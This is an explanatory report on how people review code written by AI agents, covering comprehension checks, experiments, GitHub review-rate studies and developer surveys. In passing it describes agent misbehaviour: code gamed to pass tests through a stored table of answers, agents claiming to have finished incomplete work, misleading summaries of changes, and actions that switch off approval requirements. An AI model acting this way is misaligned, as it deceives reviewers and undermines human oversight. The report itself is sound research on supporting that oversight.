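A comprehension check requires people to show that they understand a change before it can proceed, either by answering questions about it or by explaining how it works. Teams could once assume that at least one person understood each change, because a colleague had written it. But when an agent writes the code, the person who requested it may understand it no better than the reviewer does. The check is meant to prevent people from approving a change that none of them understands.

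### What a check consists of

Checks vary a great deal, and evidence about one design may not apply to another. The main choices are these:

| Choice | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the questions | The agent that wrote the change | A colleague, or a program that runs the code to get the answers |
| What people may consult | The code, the agent's summary and an AI | The code and the task |
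| What counts as passing | Any answer, or enough attempts | An answer that matches what the code does |
| What a failure blocks | Nothing, but the team keeps a record | The merge |

Even a strict check can let reviewers look at the code, since they will have it on screen when they decide. Letting them use an AI is different because it can supply the whole answer.

Teams also have to decide who takes the check. Some question the developer who instructed the agent, and others question the reviewer.

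The choice of questions matters most for catching flaws. Suppose a reviewer has to answer three questions about the basket function that contains the stored table of answers.

| Question | Expected answer | What the reviewer needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| What does this change add to the checkout? | 10% off sums of 100 or more | Read the summary |
| Why does the function turn the list of prices into a tuple? | Python can't use a list to look something up in this kind of table, but it can use a tuple | Read one line and know some Python |
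| What does the function return for two items at 60? | No total | Follow the code on an input that the tests don't cover |

A reviewer can get full marks on the first two without noticing that the code is gamed. The answer to the first isn't true of the code, which contains no discount rule. The second is a reasonable technical question, but it doesn't prompt the reviewer to ask why a function that should add up prices is looking them up. In a longer change, the table might be in a different file.

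The third question exposes the gamed code. A reviewer who trusts the summary will answer 108, be wrong, and have to go back to the code. This works only if the answer key comes from running the function. An AI that wrote the key from the summary would also expect 108, so the reviewer would pass.

A reviewer who correctly predicts an output may not notice that it is wrong, so reviewers should also have to answer the question "Is that what the task requires?" This makes them compare the code with the task.

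### The Explanation Gate

In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested a strict check on 78 novices. They were computer science students and recent graduates of coding courses who knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a tool for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build a web application that let students log in and choose courses, and warned them about timetable clashes.

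The experiment randomly assigned participants to three groups of 26. The first worked without AI. The second could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely and insert its code with one click. The third had the same AI, but a window called the Explanation Gate blocked each substantial piece of generated code until the participant explained its logic and how it handled "state updates" (changes to the data the page is showing).

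A second AI model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 1 to 5, and participants needed at least a 3 to pass. Saying that a button adds a course to the list earned a 1. To get a 3, they had to describe cause and effect, for example that the program waits for the database to confirm an enrolment before it updates the list. Anyone who scored lower got two or three guiding questions and had to try again. Participants needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass each check.

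The experimenter then switched off the AI and planted a bug in each participant's program. The program no longer waited for the server's reply, so a course could appear to be added and then vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it by hand.

| | No AI | AI without the gate | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the finished program | 65% | 92% | 89% |
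| Average time spent building it | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Participants who fixed the bug | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The failure rate was therefore 77% without the gate and 39% with it. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 to 59 percentage points, so the gate probably helped, but by an uncertain amount. The group without AI is harder to compare with the others because it had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out.

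The experiment measured repair, so it doesn't show whether the gate helps people detect flaws. Participants knew that there was a bug and what it did. They never had to decide whether a program was sound, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate. They were also working on programs they had just built, whereas a reviewer usually reads someone else's change.

The gate's question may also have given its group an unusual advantage, because it was about how the code handled state updates, which the planted bug broke. Of the gate users who fixed the bug, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. A check can evidently help when it covers the part of the code that later fails, but a reviewer's check has to work when nobody knows which part that is.

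The gate group also spent about 16 minutes longer building the program, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself may have contributed. A fourth group that had to wait, without explaining anything, would have helped to separate the effect of waiting from that of explaining. Among the people who used the AI freely, the six who fixed the bug had asked it an average of 4.2 questions about its code, compared with 0.4 among those who failed. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern among engineers learning the Trio library. In both studies, people chose for themselves how much to ask.

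### Other ways to slow people down

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, compared seven ways of making students engage with generated code before they could use it. Students had to do one of the following:

- type over the code line by line
- put its scrambled lines in order
- find and fix errors that the AI had added
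- write the code from an outline
- answer questions about parts of it
- work out each step before seeing the corresponding line
- trace the program and predict the values of its variables

An eighth group saw the code and an explanation immediately. The 82 participants came from a university course on data structures. After four practice tasks with AI, they did two similar tasks without it.

Students who had seen the code immediately averaged 31.5 out of 100 on the unaided tasks. Those who had worked out each step averaged 58.3, and the groups that unscrambled or traced the code averaged 54.1. None of these differences was statistically reliable, because each group had only 10 or 11 people. Kazemitabaar and colleagues estimated that they would have needed 153 participants.

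They then improved the step-by-step and tracing methods and had 42 students use both, along with immediate access to the code. The new tracing method also asked students to explain what parts of the code were for.

| | Immediate access | Step-by-step questions | Tracing and explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time with the code | 8 min | 14 min | 21 min |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |
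| Later score without AI, out of 100 | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Correlation between confidence and later score | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The step-by-step questions produced the highest average in the first experiment but the lowest in this one. The differences in later scores could again be due to chance (p = 0.15), so the experiments give no clear evidence that any of the methods improved unaided work.

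Kazemitabaar and colleagues recommend the step-by-step method mainly because students' confidence matched their later scores better. That would be useful in review, where misplaced confidence is a problem. But the correlation between confidence and scores was weak, at 0.26, and the difference between that and 0.16 could easily be due to chance.

In the method closest to code review, students looked for errors added to the code. They rated it 72.7 out of 100 for frustration, compared with 46.7 for immediate access, and several found the errors more confusing than instructive. Students could ask for hints, the last of which showed the corrected line. Kazemitabaar and colleagues did not report how many errors students found without help, and the code in every other condition was correct, so these experiments don't measure detection either.

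A comprehension check could also reduce testing. Students with immediate access to the finished code ran it an average of 3.9 times, but those who had traced it in the first experiment ran it only 0.6 times. This was reasonable when the code was known to be correct, since they had already watched it run on one example. But a reviewer who skips testing after passing a check might miss a flaw that a few more inputs would have revealed.

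The Explanation Gate may have had a clearer effect because participants repaired the same program they had explained, whereas Kazemitabaar and colleagues' students had to apply what they had learned to new tasks. If so, a check might help people with the code it covers but do little to preserve their general ability to review. Neither team tested people again weeks or months later.

Both teams also studied beginners. Sankaranarayanan notes that a gate could only add effort for experienced programmers who already understand the code. Researchers could test this by adding a fourth group to the experiment proposed for failure prediction. Reviewers in this group would take a comprehension check of the same length before deciding.

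### Checks that developers already use

Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by software practitioners, about losing track of how AI-written systems work. Several of the practices they describe are comprehension checks:

- One developer's rule is never to ship code they can't explain.
- Another source recommends that at least one person fully understand each AI-written change before the team releases it.
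- Another expects the author of a change to explain how it normally works, how it can fail and why they chose this approach.
- One source describes setting up an agent to quiz developers about the code and to block a commit, which saves edits to the project's history, until they can explain it.

Tavantzis and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask the author to explain the reasoning behind a change. They suggest that if the author can't, the team should fill that gap in understanding before merging rather than reject the change because of it.

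Other developers limit how much code they have to understand at once. One has a personal rule never to generate more than they can review in a sitting. Such a limit makes a comprehension check more feasible, because reviewers can't answer detailed questions about a change they haven't had time to read, but it doesn't itself test understanding.

Some people rewrite the code instead of answering questions about it. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, analysed the diaries of 207 students who built an app in teams. One student described rewriting AI-generated code and making sure they understood it before using it. The closest experimental test is Kazemitabaar and colleagues' first experiment, in which one group typed over the generated code. Those students took 17 minutes on average, compared with 10 for students with immediate access, and some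 found it tedious. But copying each line is easier than rewriting a function in one's own way, so their results are weak evidence about that student's habit.

These accounts show that developers use or recommend such checks, but not that the checks work. Tavantzis and colleagues did not measure how common each practice is, and they left testing the practices' effectiveness to future research. Ahmad did not compare students who rewrote code with those who didn't.

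### Whether there is a minimum level of understanding

A team that uses a comprehension check has to decide how much understanding is enough to pass. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding someone in a particular role needs to oversee an AI's work. In their view, a person below this threshold can still click "approve" but no longer has real control.

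To meet the threshold, a person must be able to verify an output rather than just judge that it looks plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and ask for help. Strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in another. For software, Lin and colleagues suggest testing these abilities without AI, for example by having people diagnose planted bugs or explain conditions the program must always satisfy. In the basket example, one such condition is that a discounted total can never exceed the sum of the prices.

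Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly at the threshold. They support this with a theoretical argument, but don't give a value for the threshold or an experiment that locates it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes examinations by independent auditors and notes that the framework doesn't specify how to apply it to the oversight of advanced AI.

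The test suggested earlier, which would compare reviewers' understanding of each change with whether they catch its flaws, could also reveal a threshold. Suppose understanding is scored from 0 to 10. The table shows two made-up patterns that start and end at the same hit rates.

| Understanding score | Hit rate with a sharp threshold at 6 | Hit rate with a gradual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
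| 5 | 20% | 45% |
| 6 | 70% | 50% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |

A sharp threshold would be fairly easy to find. By the sample-size formula used earlier, researchers would need about 15 flawed changes at each score to detect a jump from 20% to 70%, but over 1,500 to detect a rise from 45% to 50%. These numbers would be higher in practice because the researchers wouldn't know in advance where the jump was, and the same people would make repeated judgements. Still, a moderately large experiment that found no jump would be good evidence against a sharp threshold.

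The measure of understanding would have to be independent of bug-finding. Otherwise the result would be circular, because people who pass a test by diagnosing planted bugs will be better at finding planted bugs.

Even a clear jump might apply to only one kind of flaw. A reviewer can catch `>` in place of `>=` by understanding a single comparison, but has to know how the whole checkout works to notice that nothing calls the function. The two flaws could have different thresholds, and so could two codebases. Lin and colleagues accept that the threshold depends on the field and the role, and say they left it abstract so that each field could define its own.

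The existing evidence can't show whether reviewers become much better at finding flaws above some threshold of understanding or improve gradually. Oertel and colleagues found that people searched faster in programs they felt they understood better, but they assumed the same proportional gain for each extra point of rated understanding, so their analysis could not have revealed a threshold. The pass mark in the Explanation Gate came from a scale that teachers use to grade understanding, not from data on who went on to find bugs. If hit rates rise gradually with understanding, a team can still set a pass mark, but it will have to trade off missed flaws against reviewers' time.

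### How checks fail

The easiest way to cheat on a comprehension check is to ask an AI for the answer. Participants in the Explanation Gate experiment had an AI assistant in the same program, and Sankaranarayanan describes nothing that stopped them from pasting in its explanation. The software saved the scores but not the explanations, so nobody can check how often this happened or whether GPT-4o marked them fairly.

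Lin and colleagues argue that people should take comprehension checks unaided, because the checks need to show whether they can still reason when the AI is unavailable or wrong. This rule is hard to enforce when reviewers use their own computers. A colleague could instead ask a question aloud and follow up on a vague reply, but that takes a second person's time.

People also have more reason to cheat when a bad score can hurt them. Tavantzis and colleagues advise companies not to use comprehension scores to judge individuals, since employees might then hide what they don't understand. A check that blocks a merge creates some of the same pressure, even if the team keeps no scores.

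A check can also mislead honest reviewers if the questions come from the agent's own account of its work. Suppose the agent misreads the task as giving the discount on each item priced at 100 or more, and writes a quiz asking when customers get 10% off. A reviewer who has read the task carefully will answer "when the basket comes to 100 or more", which is what the shop wanted, but this will be marked wrong and the reviewer will learn to accept the agent's mistake.

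Students in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' first experiment described a milder version of this. The step-by-step questions all led towards the AI's solution, and one student who used them reported "constantly guessing what the AI was doing". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. For a comprehension check, this means basing the questions on the task and getting the answers by running the code. Having a different AI model write the quiz isn't enough if that model sees only the agent's code and summary.

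Reviewers may also learn to explain code without judging it. The Explanation Gate instructed GPT-4o to assess whether the participant understood the code, not whether it was correct. Pointing out possible bugs or unusual cases could raise a score to 4 or 5, but a 3 was enough to pass. A participant could therefore clearly explain how flawed code worked and then insert it. Passing might make reviewers more confident in the code, though neither experiment tested this.

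Over time, people may treat the check as a formality. In the Explanation Gate experiment, 62% of the rejected explanations merely repeated the request or the names in the code. The guiding questions usually led people to a better answer on the next attempt, but they could also show someone which answers would pass. 72% of the gate users at first called it annoying or an obstacle, after facing it only about seven times each.

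Lin and colleagues expect prompts to become a ritual if everyone always gets the same ones, especially in companies that reward speed. They recommend asking questions specific to the change, and only where the work is new, uncertain or high-stakes. One source in Tavantzis and colleagues' review lists login systems, payments, data deletion and database changes as areas where a person should take particular responsibility for the code.

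The time a comprehension check takes is another reason to use it selectively. The typical gate user spent 14 minutes on explanations in total, roughly two minutes each time. At that rate, checking all of 200 changes would take about seven hours. If this raised the hit rate from 60% to 75% and 10 of the changes were flawed, the team would spend nearly five hours for each extra flaw it caught. No experiment has shown that a comprehension check raises the hit rate. A team that adopts one should therefore occasionally include a seeded flaw and see whether people who pass the check also reject the change.

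## What repository records show about human review of AI code

A repository holds a project's code and the history of every change to it. GitHub, a website that hosts many public repositories, also keeps the discussion around each pull request (a proposed change to the code), so researchers can study real reviews in far greater numbers than any experiment allows. Repository studies can count what reviewers did, but they can't give a hit rate, the share of flawed changes that reviewers catch, because nobody knows which of the changes are flawed.

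### What the records contain

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal review | Someone approved the change, asked for edits or left remarks | Whether they read the code first |
| Comment | Someone wrote something about the change | Whether it concerned a flaw |
| Merge | The change entered the shared codebase | Whether the change was sound |
| Revert (a change that undoes an earlier one) | Someone wanted the earlier change out | Whether it was flawed |
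| Later fix | Someone found a fault | How many other faults nobody has found |

GitHub stores an approval and the time it was given, however carefully the reviewer checked the code. It would store the same kind of record for a reviewer who approved the basket function with the stored table of answers after seeing the green tick, and for one who approved a sound version after reading it line by line and trying three baskets.

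### Review rates in AI projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield's *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes auditing developers' understanding and supports this with an analysis of 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations. The analysis covers every public repository from 179 AI developers, but only the AI projects of 45 larger organisations. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. It counts only activity in the first eight weeks after a pull request opened, so that recent changes would not look neglected merely because they had had less time to receive attention.

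Bodkin and colleagues identified AI use from three kinds of trace:

- text that some agents add to a commit, such as "Generated with Claude Code"
- the accounts from which some agents submit pull requests
- branch names with a telltale prefix, such as `codex/`

By the second quarter of 2026, such traces appeared in 17% of pull requests. The true share of pull requests involving AI is probably higher, since some tools leave no trace by default and some projects combine a change's commits on merging, which can erase the trace. The comparison group consists of changes with no detected AI use, so it may include some AI-written code.

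A merged change counted as reviewed if at least one person other than its author had submitted a formal review. The review rate for changes without detected AI use stayed at about 80%, close to its early 2024 level. The rate for changes with detected AI use was usually lower, with a median monthly gap of 8.1 percentage points.

The gap can arise even if no project treats AI code differently. Suppose one project reviews 90% of its changes and another reviews 50%, regardless of who wrote them. The first merges 900 ordinary changes and 100 AI-written ones, and the second merges 100 of each. Across both projects, people reviewed 86% of the ordinary changes but only 70% of the AI-written ones, because a larger share of the AI-written changes went to the project that reviews less.

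To check for this, Bodkin and colleagues averaged the review rates across repositories, weighting each by its number of active core contributors so that projects wouldn't dominate the result just by merging a huge number of changes. In June 2026, the weighted rates were 78.1% with detected AI use and 78.2% without it, and they found no consistent gap in the other months either. The 8.1-point difference therefore seems to come mainly from projects that merge many AI-written changes for their size and review a smaller share of them. In a typical contributor's project, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a formal review.

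Human review was much rarer for 42 accounts that the analysis calls fleet operators, each of which merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to a median of about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues did not examine what these accounts submitted, so some of it may be routine updates that need little review. The accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. This pulled down the overall review rate, which fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026, although the rate for ordinary changes barely moved.

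A formal review can also be a single click. Outside the fleet accounts, only 20% to 26% of merged changes had a comment from a person on any line of the code. Most of the reviewed changes have a verdict but no line comments to suggest what the reviewer looked at.

### Why comments per line fell

Regular contributors now submit far more code. Bodkin and colleagues followed 337 people who were active in all four quarters they studied. The median amount they submitted rose from about 6,260 lines per quarter in early 2024 to 17,720 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 183%. The increase was 202% among those with detected AI use and 132% among the rest, some of whom may have used AI undetected. These counts include generated files, so they overstate how much code people wrote or had to read.

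Over the same period, reviewers wrote far fewer comments per line. In early 2024, reviewed changes received 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, changes with detected AI use received 1.44, or 36% of the earlier level, and other changes received 1.82, or 46%. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter, the rates fell to 36% and 52% of the earlier level, so the arrival of new projects explains little of the decline. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention.

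Comments per line can fall without any change in how much a reviewer writes. Someone who leaves two comments on a 400-line change has written five per thousand lines. If the next change has 800 lines and they again leave two comments, the rate drops to 2.5. The monthly totals in the analysis make it possible to separate the two effects:

| Reviewed changes | Average lines per change | Comments per change | Comments per 1,000 lines |
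|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 366 | 1.45 | 3.96 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 603 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 772 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

If reviewers had kept writing 1.45 comments per change, the last column would still have fallen to 2.40 and 1.88, so larger changes account for most of the decline. Comments per change fell by about a quarter, and by almost the same amount whether or not the change showed traces of AI.

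It isn't clear which measure better reflects attention. If flaws are equally common in every line, a change twice as long contains twice as many, and a reviewer who still writes two comments is probably missing more of them. But the extra lines may be generated files or repetitive tests, which need few comments, and a few enormous changes can greatly raise the average. Automatic reviewers may also have made some of the comments that people used to make. The decline is a reason to look more closely at these projects, but it can't show that their reviewers catch a smaller share of flaws.

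### Who comments on agents' pull requests

Several studies draw on *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted on GitHub by August 2025. For the 33,596 pull requests in repositories with more than 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity, the collection also includes comments, review verdicts and the edits themselves. The data cover agents from mid-2025, and reviewers may respond differently to later ones.

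In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined who had reviewed these 33,596 pull requests. They found no recorded review for 61.4%. Of the pull requests with a recorded review, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI agents, 10.1% only by people, and 31.1% by both. People therefore took part in a recorded review of 15.9% of all the agents' pull requests.

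Some of the other 84% may still have been read, because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments, even though someone might have approved it silently. They may also have counted only general discussion comments. They analysed 39,122 comments, exactly the number in the collection's table of general discussion comments, while Li and colleagues stored 28,875 formal verdicts and 19,450 remarks on particular lines in separate tables. If the analysis used only the first table, some "unreviewed" changes may have had a formal approval or detailed criticism of the code.

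That would help explain why Bodkin and colleagues found formal human reviews on roughly 70% of merged AI-written changes. They also studied a later period and more prominent organisations, and excluded unmerged changes.

In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. Whether a person comments seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code, which fits the result of weighting by contributors.

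The comments themselves differed more. Of the comments people left on agents' pull requests, 25.9% were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written pull requests. Such an instruction may mean that the reviewer found a flaw, or only that an automatic check did. The remaining comments include both technical feedback and remarks such as "thanks" or "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which Duma and colleagues counted together as human review because they could not reliably separate them.

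Reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code in the conversations that *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* examined, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The extra rounds could mean that reviewers found more faults, that they were more cautious, or that agents needed several attempts to fix the same fault.

### What merges and rejections reveal

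*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that maintainers merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests and closed 21.6% without merging them. The rest were still open. Pull requests with at least one review were much more likely to be merged, and no other feature the researchers examined was as strongly linked to merging.

Review sometimes improves agents' code until it is good enough to merge, but this may not fully explain the link between review and merging. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 pull requests in detail, half of them merged, and in all 30 of the merged ones a reviewer had given concrete feedback that the agent then acted on. They suggest, however, that reviewers choose to spend time on changes that already look promising. Some projects also require an approval before merging, which would produce the same link even if nobody read the code.

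Half of all decisions on pull requests from OpenAI's Codex came within an hour, compared with 13 hours for GitHub Copilot. An hour is long enough to read a small change properly, and the person who instructed the agent may have read the code before the pull request was opened.

Rejections are no better as a count of detected flaws. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from agents by hand:

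| Apparent reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| Technical failure, such as failing tests or a comment that the change didn't work | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate or an abandoned change | 31.2% |
| Too little evidence to tell | 33.1% |

Even the first group includes changes that failed an automatic test, so a reviewer didn't need to detect the problem. Many in the last group were closed without comment. Comment counts don't settle whether reviewers detected flaws, since *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found only about 5% more review comments on unmerged pull requests than on merged ones.

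GitHub also doesn't record why a reviewer was satisfied with a change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. These are self-reported standards, and nobody compared them with the same people's reviews.

### Bugs that surface after merging

A flaw that reviewers miss may need a bug fix later. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh compared 2,275 merged changes from agents with 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects. They report that agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

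Researchers usually identify these bug-inducing commits by finding a commit that repaired a bug and looking up which earlier commit last changed the lines it altered. This would work for the basket function with `total > 100`, because the repair edits the faulty line. It works badly if the bug is that the checkout page never calls the function, because the repair adds a line and there is no faulty line to trace. The method also misses every bug that nobody has fixed yet. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data in November 2025, and almost two thirds of the agents' pull requests they had gathered came from Codex, which OpenAI released that May. Most of the agents' bugs therefore had at most six months to be found.

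The result is reassuring about merged code, but it doesn't show that agents write code as well as people do. Maintainers merged 77% of the agents' pull requests they had decided on, compared with about 85% of the human-written ones. If the rejected changes were worse than the merged ones, reviewers had removed more bad code from the agents' group before the comparison. The tasks also differed. Agents mainly did repetitive, well-structured work, where bugs are probably less common.

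### Why a flat revert rate is hard to interpret

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company that set out to double its developers' output. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Each developer was submitting about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before. Yet the proportion merged hardly changed, and reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, a smaller increase than in output.

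People seem to have stayed careful with the AI-written changes they did review. These changes received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The main shift was that many pull requests no longer reached a human reviewer.

The merge rate can't show whether this did any harm, since a more lenient review would also keep it high. Reverts look more informative, because someone has to want the change undone. But a change is reverted for being flawed only if three things happen:

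```
revert rate = p · (1 − H) · d
```

Here p is the prevalence of flaws, H is the hit rate, and d is the share of missed flaws that someone later finds and removes by reverting the change. If H and d fall together, the revert rate can stay the same. The table shows this using made-up numbers, with p fixed at 5%.

| | Before | More output, review as good | More output, worse review |
|---|---|---|---|
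| Changes reviewed | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Flawed changes | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Caught in review | 30 (60%) | 54 (60%) | 18 (20%) |
| Missed | 20 | 36 | 72 |
| Later reverted | 10 (half) | 18 (half) | 18 (a quarter) |
| Reverts per 100 changes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed and never reverted | 10 | 18 | 54 |

The last two columns have identical revert rates, but in the second of them three times as many flaws stay in the code or need some other repair. As agents write more of the code, d could plausibly fall. If fewer people know how a program should behave, errors may take longer to notice. When an agent can write a repair in minutes, a team may also patch a bad change instead of undoing it. Reverts also happen for reasons unrelated to flaws, such as a redesign, which is why Nachuma and Zibran decided against using them as a main outcome.

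The company's figures are evidence that dropping human review did not let through many obvious, serious bugs, since those should have made reverts rise faster than output. But subtle flaws, like the missing equals sign in the basket function, could have doubled without changing the figures much.

Researchers can also re-examine merged code without waiting for users to complain. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) did this with Bandit, a program that looks for insecure patterns in Python code. Bandit raised at least one warning in 49 of 322 merged changes (15.3%), and some merged changes with new warnings had no visible discussion of them. These warnings are only possible missed flaws, since Bandit also flags harmless code and a reviewer may have judged the line safe. Running a random sample of merged changes on new inputs, as Rajan did with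 training data, would give firmer evidence of what reviewers had let through.

### Which changes end up in the data

Comparisons between AI-written and human-written changes also depend on who assigns work to agents and what work they assign. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe two Codex changes in the same project. One adjusted a test setting, passed all 14 automatic checks and was merged within about a day, with no recorded discussion by a human reviewer. The other was much broader, needed several revisions and took about two weeks. A dataset full of changes like the first will show fast reviews with little discussion, even if the reviewers are careful. Some pull requests aren't meant for use. In the study of refactoring changes, maintainers sometimes explained that they had only been testing what an agent could do.

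*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that reviewers approved AI-assisted changes faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from contributors who owned none of the project's code than when they came from core members. For changes written without AI, the pattern was the reverse. Reviewers may be too trusting of non-owners who use AI, or non-owners may use AI mostly for small, simple changes, and review times alone can't show which explanation is right.

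The choice of repositories matters too. A project with over 100 stars has an audience that may notice bugs, and an open-source maintainer can ignore a stranger's pull request more easily than an employee can ignore a colleague's. Much of the discussion inside a company may happen in meetings or private messages, which leave nothing on GitHub. Bodkin and colleagues also had to leave out organisations whose public code showed almost no traces of AI, because internal tools or merging habits may have hidden those traces. The analysis could therefore be missing the companies that automate most heavily.

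Undisclosed AI use makes AI-written and human-written pull requests look more alike than they are. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from the supposedly human-written group because agents had created them, which left 5,574 for the comparison. They could find only those with some visible sign of AI use, such as an agent's name in the description. Suppose AI-written changes introduce bugs 10% of the time and human-written ones 5% of the time, but 40% of the changes in the "human" group are AI-written. The bug rate in that group will be 7%, so the measured gap will be three percentage points instead of five. The same mixing could hide part of a real difference in review rates or in comments per line.

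## What developers and companies report

Researchers can't tell from repository records whether the person who clicked "approve" had read the code, but they can ask developers in a survey. In the most detailed survey so far, half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

### How developers say they check an agent's code

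For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The developers described how they review what an agent writes and could name several methods.

| Method | Developers who use it |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect the diff | 56% |
| Work out the approach behind the change | 53% |
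| Rely on automated tests | 38% |
| Ask another developer | 21% |
| Ask another AI tool | 12% |

The most common method would catch a misread requirement. But 44% of respondents did not say they inspect the diff, and a reviewer who doesn't open it won't see that the basket function is only a table of two answers.

About half of respondents (52%) said they carefully review most or all of the code. For 55%, large changes or changes to many files were difficult to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents produce. Agents often gave plausible but incorrect output to 39% of respondents, and 41% often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

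The 51% is not a miss rate, because people who find subtle problems hard to spot may still spot them, while others may think the task is easy because they never learn what they missed.

Developers who said they review code carefully also did not reliably supervise the agent more carefully. While it works, an agent may ask for permission to run a command or read a file of passwords, and 64% of the developers often approved at least one kind of request without looking closely. This included 61% of those who said they review code carefully and 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the diff does not make up for careless approvals, because some actions, such as switching off a project's approval requirement, never appear in it.

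Wu and colleagues sought a range of experiences rather than a representative sample. They recruited 124 of the developers through social media (mainly LinkedIn) and referrals, and 79 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Almost two thirds lived in the United States. All were using agents at the time, so the survey excludes any developers who had given up on them because checking the code took too long.

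The $6 payment also seems to have attracted fake responses. The researchers received 583 submissions and removed 251 because respondents finished implausibly fast. They also rejected one in which an answer began "A strong survey response would be:". The main results went in the same direction in both recruitment groups, which suggests that the screening didn't create them. If the 203 had been a random sample, the 51% would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Recruitment could have shifted it further, by an amount nobody can calculate.

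### A survey with an interested sponsor

LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders ...* that 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The other 74% may include many who were fairly confident.

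CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if people believe that human reviewers are overwhelmed. Its chief executive told Kerner that the company releases most of its own low-risk changes without human review. A sponsor may influence which questions a survey asks and which results it emphasises, but the answers could still be true. Wu's respondents, whom no vendor had recruited, also struggled with large changes.

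The answers also show that "manual review" can be superficial. 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Someone who understands only the intent would miss a detail like the missing equals sign in `total > 100`.

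Many companies have added AI reviewers. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This verification can remove false alarms, but it can't catch flaws the tool didn't flag.

### Why people approve code they haven't understood

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations who build coding agents or similar tools. Most of the interviewees work at large technology companies. The paper uses the term "comprehension debt" for what a team takes on when it accepts code before its developers can explain, modify and maintain it safely, knowing that it is putting off the work of understanding the code.

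Interviewees mostly blamed the volume of code. One said a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines and were now 10,000 or 20,000, and that "people have started to give up" on reading them. Even at 500 lines an hour, reading 20,000 lines would take 40 hours. Some of this code is unnecessary. The same interviewee reported 1,000 duplicated lines and a function that nothing called. The agent had left the old version in place, so readers had to understand both.

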